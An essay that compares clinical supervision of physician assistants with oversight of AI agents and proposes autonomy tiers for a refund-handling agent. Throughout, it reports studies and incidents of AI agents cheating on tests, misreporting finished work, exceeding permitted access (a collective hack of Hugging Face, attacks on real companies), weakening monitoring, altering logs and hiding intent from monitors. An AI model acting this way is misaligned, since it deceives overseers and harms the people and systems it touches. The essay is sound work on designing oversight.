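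When an AI agent's underlying model changes, restrictions on the agent should carry over automatically, but credit for good results normally should not. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the AI security company Gray Swan, includes two versions of Google's Gemini 4 from November 2026. Gemini 4 Hydrogen cheated in 18.6 percent of test runs and Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent. A company that switched from one to the other could roughly halve or double its agent's rate of cheating without changing the product's name, so agents need tighter rules than clinicians do.

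### Shared faults

Suppose each of ten PAs has a 1 percent chance of not knowing about a dangerous drug interaction. If their gaps in knowledge are independent, the chance that none of them knows about it is practically zero. With ten copies of one model, that chance is 1 percent. The average number of patients harmed is the same in both cases, but with the copies the harm comes all at once, and no copy is likely to notice another's mistake.

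Buying models from several companies does less to prevent shared errors than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies.

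*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models on 568 forecasting questions. These figures probably overstate how much the models share flaws, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that whether models agree "too much" depends on how much agreement one expected, since some questions are just hard. Different clinicians also miss the same hard cases.

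Shared faults also make auditing easier. A supervisor who wants to know the error rates of ten PAs needs a sample from each, but ten copies doing the same kind of work have a single error rate, so one sample covers them all. A company can therefore review fewer tasks per agent, but it should introduce new versions more gradually, perhaps by giving each one a tenth of the tasks for its first week.

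Agents can also pick up bad behavior from each other. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments in which 20,111 agents worked on programming problems that each included a faulty test that correct code failed. An agent could submit correct code anyway, report the fault, or cheat, against the instructions, by writing code designed to pass the test. With one OpenAI model, 7 percent of agents working alone cheated. In teams, 94 percent of agents cheated after they saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work.

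Cheating spread even when it was rejected. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw them also cheated. Warnings from honest agents worked better. With one cheater on the team and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated, but only 12 did after one warning and two after a second. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

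All the tasks were programming problems, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, so the results don't show how often this happens at work. Hospitals discuss errors openly so staff can learn from them, but these results suggest that a company may need to remove a rejected cheat from its agents' shared record. It should also test agents in groups, because Vaid's agents mostly behaved well alone.

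### The attack on Hugging Face

The most serious known group failure happened in July 2026, when OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents through a test of hacking ability. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the records on behalf of METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organizations, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in a several-day hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

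Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, and they were looking for ways to fool the automated scoring. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. More than 90 percent of the 533 agents active on their message board at the height of the attack quickly joined in. Their written reasoning shows they recognized the attack as out of scope and unethical but considered it useful to the group. Some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others.

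About 95 percent of the agents were copies of one internal research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release, and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards for the test. The incident is therefore a poor guide to how often an office agent will misbehave, but it is much better evidence that faults can spread through a large group of agents in hours.

Supervision ratios assume that most agents carry on normally while the supervisor deals with one, so hospitals don't plan for 700 physician assistants to abandon their patients and join the same improper project. Assigning fewer agents to each supervisor would hardly have helped in OpenAI's case. A company also needs rules for the whole group that set which agents can reach one another, how many can run at once, and when to pause them all. Since OpenAI's attempt to isolate the agents failed, someone should also check whether agents are communicating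 when they shouldn't be able to.

### Good faith

Clinical supervision relies on practitioners to accept it and to behave much the same when nobody is watching, but some don't. *What Happens When an ED Chart Shows PA 'Went Rogue?'* (2017) describes a PA who got an emergency physician's signature by leaving out important parts of the patient's history and examination. The patient died after being treated for the wrong condition. Supervision rules treat such cases as exceptions, but it's less clear that companies can do the same with AI agents.

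Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which its models broke into real companies' systems during security exercises. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the real internet. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company, assumed the company was part of the exercise, and attacked it. An internal research model stopped once it realized its surroundings were real, but it usually continued when Anthropic reran the situation.

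Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence, no coordination with other agents and no goal beyond the assigned task. It faulted the models for recklessness and for biased reasoning, in which they interpreted evidence in whatever way justified continuing. They resembled a resident who keeps finding reasons to believe that a patient is a training dummy, and so takes risks that would be reasonable only with a dummy.

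Observation may also matter. When Anthropic questioned Mythos 5 afterwards, the model was more willing to admit possible harm if told that no outside observer would see its answers.

Tests before release had shown no sign of misbehavior this severe. In a later simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for two newer models. The newer models did so only after stating that the environment was simulated, which was true. The test therefore can't show what they would do if they believed the harm was real.

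Models also differ widely in how often they cheat on ordinary work. Gray Swan tested 20 models in 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8 percent of runs, while Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8 percent. In one example, an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

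No single level of supervision can suit agents that differ this much. Even one model's average doesn't show whether its cheating is concentrated in a few scenarios or spread across all of them. A model that cheated in every run of one scenario and never in the other 24 would average 4 percent, and so would a model that cheated in 4 percent of runs in every scenario. A list of permitted tasks could exclude the kind of task on which the first model cheats, but the second model would need random checks on all its work.

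*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) covers 8,600 sessions in which people used coding agents for real work. In a public collection of sessions, agents seriously overstated their success in 1.8 percent and seriously weakened monitoring or review without permission in 1.9 percent. One agent reported converting a set of tests after deleting one it couldn't convert. Both rates were close to zero in sessions from Zhang's own organization, Transluce, so the users, the tasks or the choice of model probably matter a lot. At a rate of 1.8 percent, an agent that completed 500 tasks a day would produce about nine seriously misleading reports a day.

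Given these findings, agents need tighter rules than most clinicians do. A supervisor should check an agent's work directly rather than accept the agent's own report as proof that it finished. Some checks should be unannounced and cover real work, because good behavior in obvious tests may not predict behavior elsewhere. The company also needs limits that don't depend on the agent's cooperation, such as denying it access to systems it doesn't need. According to The Decoder, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) warns that even a constant rate of cheating could become more dangerous, because more capable models may cheat in ways that are harder to detect and do more damage.

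### Liability and discipline

Patients who sue a supervised practitioner often sue the supervisor too. ACEP, the emergency physicians' association, cites research finding that about 80 percent of lawsuits against nurse practitioners also named the supervising physician.

*Liability of physicians supervising nonphysician clinicians* (Paterick, Waterhouse and colleagues, 2014) distinguishes direct liability, for failing to supervise as the state requires, from vicarious liability, for the practitioner's own substandard care. An employer can be vicariously liable without having done anything wrong. According to the American Association for Physician Leadership, careful hiring, training and supervision are no defense if an employee is negligent at work. The lawyers Rymarski and Lavoie write that Massachusetts physicians who employ a PA are always responsible for the PA's acts, so co-signing a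 chart does not change this liability.

A supervisor's direct liability depends on what the supervisor agreed to do and what they actually did. ECRI's *Negligent Supervision* (2016) reports an Indiana appeals court's ruling that a physician who agrees to oversee a nurse practitioner's prescribing owes the nurse practitioner's patients reasonable care in that oversight. The physician whom the PA misled in the emergency department was not held liable, partly because the records showed the PA had disclosed only some of the facts. Another physician, who had barely overseen a PA, faced a $500,000 verdict after the PA prescribed the wrong drug and dose and the patient died.

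A supervisor's liability usually shrinks as the practitioner gains independence. According to the malpractice insurer MLMIC, New York treats a nurse practitioner with more than 3,600 hours of practice as independent, so a physician who never discussed the case is less likely to be vicariously liable. Snyder, Moore and Kang, who write about emergency departments, say liability depends mainly on whether the physician could control what the nurse or PA did.

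An AI agent can't pay damages or lose a license, so people and companies have to answer for what it does. The table applies the idea of control to those people and companies. The table is an inference from the clinical cases, not settled law.

| Who | What they control | What they might answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training, tests before release, new versions | Reckless behavior that reasonable testing would have found |
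| Company that deploys the agent | Tools, permissions, monitoring | Letting the agent change a live database without approval |
| User | The task, and any approvals | Requesting something improper, or approving an obviously dangerous plan |

Several parties may share the blame for an agent's mistake. In Anthropic's incidents, an outside partner built the exercises, a configuration mistake opened the internet connection, and Anthropic trained the models and ran them without the safeguards it gives customers. Each party could blame the others. In medicine, vicarious liability avoids this problem by letting the patient sue the employer, however the mistake happened. A company could do something similar internally by naming one person to answer for each agent before it starts work. To do more than take the blame, that person needs the time to review the work and the power to stop it.

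Discipline also needs a different approach. A PA who hears that a colleague lost a license has a reason to be careful, but there is no good reason to expect an agent to respond the same way. Developers can penalize bad behavior in training, though this can backfire. Vaid cites a 2025 study by Baker and colleagues in which training penalized a model when a monitor found signs of cheating in its reasoning. After enough of this training, the model still cheated but no longer revealed its intention in its reasoning.

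Discipline for an AI system should therefore look more like an accident investigation. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to establish whether particular training caused the misbehavior and whether the developer's fix would address that cause. This can be difficult, as when Anthropic searched its training data for the source of Mythos 5's biased reasoning and found no single cause. Fines and lawsuits are still useful, but they have to target the companies, which can respond to them.

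### What is easier to supervise in an AI agent

A developer can return an agent to the same moment hundreds of times and change one detail, while a supervisor sees how a resident handles a particular emergency only once. By doing this, Anthropic found that its research model had stopped partly by luck, and that Opus 4.7 was much less likely to attack when there were signs that nobody had authorized the attack.

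Repetition also makes rare errors easier to measure. In a few days, many copies of an agent could work through the 30,000 simulated cases needed to rule out a fatal mistake rate of one in 10,000, if a program can grade them. This supports looser rules on how long an agent must work under supervision, but only for situations the tests cover. Anthropic had never tested its models on an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution, so it couldn't learn from its tests what they would do in one.

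The second advantage is that a log can record everything an agent did, unlike a PA's note. For reversible work, good logs could reasonably replace live supervision. But Wijk and colleagues found altered entries in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, all apparently small tests by the agents. So a separate system that the agent can't reach should keep the log.

Software can read far more transcripts than people could. Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that the first scan flagged. At five minutes each, one person would have needed about 380 years of full-time work to read the flagged transcripts.

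AI reviewers have their own weaknesses. One of Anthropic's monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's argument that the environment was simulated. Wijk and colleagues used copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, to review agents, and found that the copies often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agent under review. Kim and colleagues found that AI judges overrate models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company.

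The clinical rule on how many records a person must read can therefore be looser for agents, but the rules for choosing and testing the reviewer should be stricter. It would make sense for the reviewer to come from a different developer and to judge the agent's actions before reading its explanations. People should also measure what the reviewer misses. The US standards agency NIST had people confirm each successful case of cheating that its software detected, which removes false alarms but doesn't find missed cases. UK AISI also tested its monitor on known examples of cheating to estimate how many it would miss.

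Finally, a company can cut off an agent's access in seconds. This makes it safer to try giving an agent more freedom on reversible work, but the company has to notice the problem first. Anthropic didn't identify one of its January 2026 incidents until August. If an agent does 500 tasks a day and is audited once a week, the agent could repeat a mistake 3,500 times before anyone knows to stop it. Permissions that expire by default would limit the damage without waiting for an audit. A hospital couldn't work with licenses that lapsed every evening, but a company can give an agent access to one customer's records that lasts only as long as one task.

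## Combining the rules into autonomy tiers for an AI agent

A company can combine task lists, ratios, reviews and thresholds into autonomy tiers, much as a hospital does for a trainee. Several groups have published such schemes, but few have tested any part of them.

### Published schemes

Feng and colleagues illustrate the five user roles in their scale with one job, a report on how generative AI has affected the American economy. A collaborator, one step above the operator, splits the job with the agent and can take over any part of it. A consultant comments on the agent's plans and drafts but can't edit them directly. An approver steps in only when the agent gets stuck, needs a password or reaches a consequential action. An observer can read the log and press an emergency off-switch.

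They also propose autonomy certificates. A developer would give an outside body the agent and evidence that the agent never works above a stated level of autonomy. If the body's own tests confirmed this, it would certify the agent for one setting, and the developer would have to renew the certificate after changing the model, the tools or the setting. The certificate would show how much the agent involves people, but not whether that is enough for the work to be safe.

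*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes an ExxonMobil scheme that rates each AI system's capability and permission separately, from 1 to 5. Capability sets the highest permission a system can have, and the company lowers the permission until it finds the risk acceptable. Hospitals do something similar when they withhold permission for an operation that a surgeon knows how to perform. ExxonMobil has two systems in use, each with permission one level below its capability. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling data, but people approve the consequential repairs because a bad one could corrupt other data. The other only advises oil field engineers, because a wrong choice of equipment is hard to undo once it is underground. Zheng and colleagues give no figures on errors or accidents.

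*The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) proposes promoting an agent one skill at a time, which resembles an entrustment decision. The agent first observes, then writes practice drafts, then drafts work for approval, and finally acts alone. For most promotions, the share of its work that people correct must be below a set limit and lower than it was three review periods earlier. Any automated quality score must also be high enough. A person must then authorize the promotion, but demotion is automatic. Taken literally, the formula would never promote an agent that needed no corrections in either period, because its correction rate would not have fallen.

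Weber and Taneja ran a small pilot with 40 to 60 prompts per condition and an AI model as the judge. When the request topic changed, the average quality score fell to 0.930, and a different way of generating answers raised it to 0.957. The pilot didn't test the promotion or demotion rules.

Cloud Security Alliance's *The Agentic Trust Framework* (2026) names its four levels Intern, Junior, Senior and Principal. An agent must spend at least two weeks as an Intern, four as a Junior and eight as a Senior before moving up. It also needs more than 95 percent accuracy to become a Senior and more than 99 percent to become a Principal. The framework's only evidence is a story about a healthcare IT team that approved more than 95 percent of its agent's recommendations unchanged. A high approval rate is weak evidence, as Anthropic's permission prompts showed, and weeks measure an agent's experience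 no better than hours do. The alliance kept the four levels in *Operationalizing the Agentic Control Plane* (2026).

Other proposals also make autonomy easier to lose than to gain. *HAIF* (Bara, 2026) requires at least three work cycles before an agent's first promotion, five before its second and eight before its third, but lets any team member demote it immediately. *Soei* (2026) would automatically demote a coding agent if, for example, a model upgrade made its results worse. *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko, 2026) suggests starting with alerts, moving to recommendations, and allowing limited action only after convincing evidence. None of these sources shows that its promotion rules prevent harm.

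### An illustration with 2,000 requests a week

Suppose a company's agent handles 2,000 customer account requests a week. Of these, 1,600 are refunds of up to $50, which the company can usually reverse. Another 350 are refunds of $50 to $500, and 50 are account closures that permanently delete the customer's data. People handle refunds over $500. These figures are invented.

The simplest check would be to review a random 5 percent of the agent's decisions, or 100 a week. If 1 percent of the decisions were wrong, the sampling formula for chart audits gives a 63 percent chance that a week's sample would contain at least one error. But the sample would include only two or three closures, where an error does the most damage.

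Having a person review every action wouldn't work well either. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* warns that this produces rubber-stamp approvals. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* recommends human oversight of high-risk actions, such as large refunds and canceled orders, until the agent has shown it is reliable. The company therefore needs to know how reliable the agent must be for each kind of request.

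Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, offers a way to work this out. Suppose a share *q* of decisions is wrong, and a reviewer takes an average of *κ* minutes to find an error that is there. The first minute of checking then has a chance of about *q*/*κ* of finding an error. If an error that gets through costs *c* minutes of someone's time, and fixing one beforehand costs *R* minutes, finding it saves *c* − *R* minutes. Checking is worthwhile when

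*q*(*c* − *R*)/*κ* > 1

or, rearranged, when *q* is greater than *κ*/(*c* − *R*).

Suppose *κ* is three minutes, *R* is five minutes, and a reviewer's time costs $30 an hour, so that $50 is worth 100 minutes.

| Request | Cost of an error | Error rate above which checking each case pays |
|---|---|---|
| Refund up to $50 | $50, or 100 minutes | 3.2% |
| Refund of $50 to $500 | $500, or 1,000 minutes | 0.3% |
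| Account closure | $10,000, or 20,000 minutes | 0.015% |

To earn promotion, the agent should show that its error rate is below the figure in the last column. The tests below assume that reviewers catch 70 percent of errors. For small refunds, the company could require 400 reviewed cases with at most three errors found. An agent with a 3.2 percent error rate would pass about 2 percent of the time, and one with a 1 percent error rate would pass 69 percent of the time. For larger refunds, the equivalent test is 4,000 cases with at most three errors found. An agent with a 0.3 percent error rate would pass about 3 percent of the time.

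By the rule of three, however, the agent would need about 20,000 closures without an error, which would take nearly eight years at 50 a week. A person should therefore approve every closure. The company could also suspend each account for 30 days before deleting anything. Customers could then undo most mistakes, and the agent could reasonably handle the suspensions with less supervision.

### The rules for each kind of request

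The table sets out the full scheme. A "copy" is one running instance of the agent. A "serious error" means paying the wrong person, getting around a limit, or reporting work that the agent didn't do. The last column shows what supports each choice.

| Rule | Refunds up to $50 | Refunds of $50 to $500 | Account closures | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task limit | Duplicate or mistaken charges, up to $10,000 a day in total | The same charges, up to $15,000 a day in total | Only when the account holder asks | Clinical evidence for bounded tasks; judgement for the amounts |
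| Approval | Before payment during the trial; afterwards, a random 100 a week reviewed after payment | Before payment; after promotion, a random 70 a week reviewed the next day | Before every closure | Evidence on AI for limiting approvals; judgement for where to keep them |
| Escalation triggers | Customer returns about the same charge; second failed attempt | The same, plus recently changed bank details | Unpaid balance, open dispute or doubt about identity | Clinical evidence, though mixed, for fixed triggers; judgement for this list |
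| Supervision ratio | One supervisor to eight copies | One supervisor to two copies | One copy, sharing the small-refund supervisor | Clinical evidence that ratios matter; judgement for the numbers |
| Record for promotion | 400 reviewed cases, at most three errors found and none serious | 4,000 reviewed cases, at most three errors found and none serious | No promotion | Judgement, with the arithmetic above |
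| Demotion | Four errors in a week's sample, or one serious error | Two errors in four weeks' samples, or one serious error | After one wrong closure, people do the work by hand | Evidence on AI for fast demotion; judgement for the counts |

In the trial for small refunds, the agent could start with 100 a week, each approved before payment, while staff handle the other 1,500 as before. The trial would last four weeks, long enough to include most of a monthly billing cycle. It resembles the first phase of Utah's pilots. The trial for larger refunds would take 11 to 12 weeks if the agent handled all 350 a week.

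The supervision ratios come from the expected workload. Suppose the agent escalates 4 percent of small refunds and each takes five minutes. Each of the eight copies then needs attention 1.7 percent of the time, and at least two need it at once only 0.7 percent of the time, by the earlier overlap formula. Approving 350 larger refunds at five minutes each takes 29 hours a week, and approving 50 closures at ten minutes each takes eight. Reviewing the sample of small refunds, at four minutes each, brings the total to about 50 hours. Two full-time supervisors can handle that and still have time for busy periods. It also makes sense to limit each supervisor to 12 approvals of larger refunds an hour, so that they don't skim when the queue is long.

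The demotion rule for small refunds allows for bad luck. If reviewers catch 70 percent of errors, an agent with a steady 1 percent error rate would have about a 25 percent chance each year of losing its independence by chance. If its error rate rose to 5 percent, the rule would have a 71 percent chance of catching the change within two weeks. The agent would make about 160 errors in those two weeks, which the company can tolerate only because each one is small.

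### Planted errors

The 63 percent figure for the weekly sample assumes that reviewers catch every error, but reviewers miss some. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with known cancers and 50 without into the ordinary work of 14 radiologists over nine months. The radiologists missed 30 percent of the cancers. Six of them later read the same cases in a laboratory, where half of the mammograms showed cancer, and missed only 12 percent. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed at work. The two settings differed in other ways, but people seem to get worse at finding something they rarely see.

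If the company's reviewers also caught 70 percent of errors, the chance of finding at least one in a week's sample would fall from 63 to 50 percent. If they caught only 13.6 percent, as the testers did in Anthropic's study of permission prompts, the chance would be 13 percent.

The company can measure its own reviewers by planting errors in their queue. British breast screening tests its readers with known cases. Chen, Dong and Gale (2014) report in *Are abnormalities missed in the PERFORMS self-assessment scheme* that readers detected an average of 82 to 93 percent of cancers in three rounds of 120 difficult cases. Those readers knew they were taking a test, so errors hidden in real work would probably measure reviewers more accurately. There is clinical evidence that this can be done, since no radiologist in the study by Evans and colleagues reported recognizing a planted case at work.

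Suppose the company plants five errors a week and requires reviewers to catch at least 16 of the 20 planted in four weeks. Reviewers who catch 90 percent of errors would pass 96 percent of the time, while those who catch half would almost never pass. The payment system must block the planted refunds, as Evans and colleagues kept their planted cases out of the official records. Staff should know that the company plants errors, but not which cases are planted.

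The planted errors should also be about as hard to find as real ones, which is difficult to arrange. If the company adds five to a sample of 100, errors make up about 6 percent of what reviewers see instead of 1 percent. The higher rate may keep reviewers alert, but they could become less careful if the company stopped planting errors.

### What happens after a change

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) proposes that an agent's permissions should not automatically carry over when its model, instructions or tools change. Gray Swan's results for two versions of Gemini 4 are evidence from AI for such a rule. But the company needn't always start again if it tests the new version on stored requests. If five decisions in 1,000 change for each kind of refund, the error rate on those requests can rise by at most half a percentage point.

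For small refunds, a rise from 1 to 1.5 percent would stay well below the 3.2 percent threshold, so sampling can continue. For larger refunds, a rise from 0.1 to 0.6 percent would cross the 0.3 percent threshold. Those refunds should again require approval before payment unless someone checks the five changed decisions and finds them correct.

An agent can also get worse without an update. *From Agents to Governance* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an imaginary hospital where a new template for medical notes pushes an agent's accuracy below 95 percent. The hospital goes back to an earlier version or, if it can't, to manual work.

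**A serious error.** Suppose the agent reports a $20 refund that it never made. The sum is small, but supervisors can no longer trust the agent's reports. All eight copies probably share the fault, so the company demotes them together. If the agent had been handling larger refunds alone, those need prior approval again. Refunds already waiting in a queue need approval too. Shajari's system is designed to catch such cases by rejecting an action at the last step if the agent has lost the permission it relied on, but Shajari has so far tested it only in scripted trading simulations.

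Demotion also requires people to take over. Approving all 1,600 small refunds would take 107 hours a week, but the two supervisors have about 42 hours left after larger refunds and closures, enough for around 640 refunds. The rest would have to wait, go to other staff or go to an earlier version of the agent without the fault. Bara treats a shortage of reviewers as a reason for demotion in itself, and recommends that people regularly do some of the work without AI so that they don't forget how. Once the company has fixed the fault, the agent should pass a new 400-case trial that includes many requests like the one it got wrong.

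**Reviewers who approve almost everything.** Suppose reviewers find two errors in 400 small refunds. If they also caught 18 of 20 planted errors, the refunds probably contain about two real errors. If they caught only five of the 20, the best estimate is eight, and the record shouldn't count toward promoting the agent. The company should give these reviewers fewer cases and have them decide each one before they see the agent's answer. Weber and Taneja also recommend periodic checks with planted errors.

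The company might use an AI reviewer instead, but that reviewer would need the same test. In an experiment, Lijo told an AI reviewer that the AI drafting short financial briefs made errors a tenth as often as it really did. The reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and passed a wrong figure in 22.5 percent of briefs instead of none. This suggests that an agent's good reputation can weaken the checks on its work, though the experiment used one model and the size of the effect may differ for others.

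### Objections

Critics could reasonably object that this much supervision takes too much time. Lijo calculates that in GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional tasks, the time people spend reviewing every output limits the older GPT-5 to 3.6 times human speed, however good its work is. In the example, suppose staff need six minutes to handle a small refund by hand, 15 minutes for a larger one and 20 minutes for a closure, for a total of 264 hours a week. Approving everything in advance would still take 144 hours. Checking only a sample of the small refunds would reduce the total to about 50 hours.

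Promoting the agent on larger refunds would save only about 22 more hours a week. Delegating those refunds with prior approval already saves 58 hours over doing them by hand, so a cautious company could stop there. But if the company handled only 50 requests a week, the scheme would probably take more time than it saved, and the company would do better to require approval for every request or not use an agent at all.

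A more worrying objection is that tiers create false reassurance. A manager who sees an agent pass a 4,000-case trial may stop thinking about what could go wrong, and the agent may later behave worse in an unusual situation than it did in the trial. For example, a manager can't learn how an agent responds to a fraudster with a convincing story by watching it process routine refunds, however many it handles.

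This is a good reason not to rely on the record alone. The daily cap limits losses even if the trial was misleading, as long as the payment system enforces it and the agent can't change it. If every small refund went to the wrong person for five days, the company would lose at most $50,000. Prior approval of closures doesn't depend on the agent's past record either, but it does require attentive reviewers. A company that couldn't afford the worst loss under its cap should lower the cap, however good the agent's record.

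Finally, companies may choose thresholds because they are convenient. Bara acknowledges that the numbers in *HAIF* are reasoned but untested estimates, and the two, four and eight weeks in the Cloud Security Alliance's framework look much like the round numbers of hours in state laws. The numbers in this example come from a formula, but the formula depends on guesses about costs. If each wrong small refund also cost the company an average of $200 in lost customers, the error rate above which checking saves money would fall from 3.2 to 0.6 percent. An agent with a 0.6 percent error rate would pass the 400-case trial about 91 percent of the time.

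Before the trial starts, a company should therefore write down the costs it assumed, so that it can't quietly lower the standard when the agent falls short. Someone who doesn't benefit from promoting the agent faster should approve those assumptions, and the company should replace them with measured costs as complaints and corrections come in.
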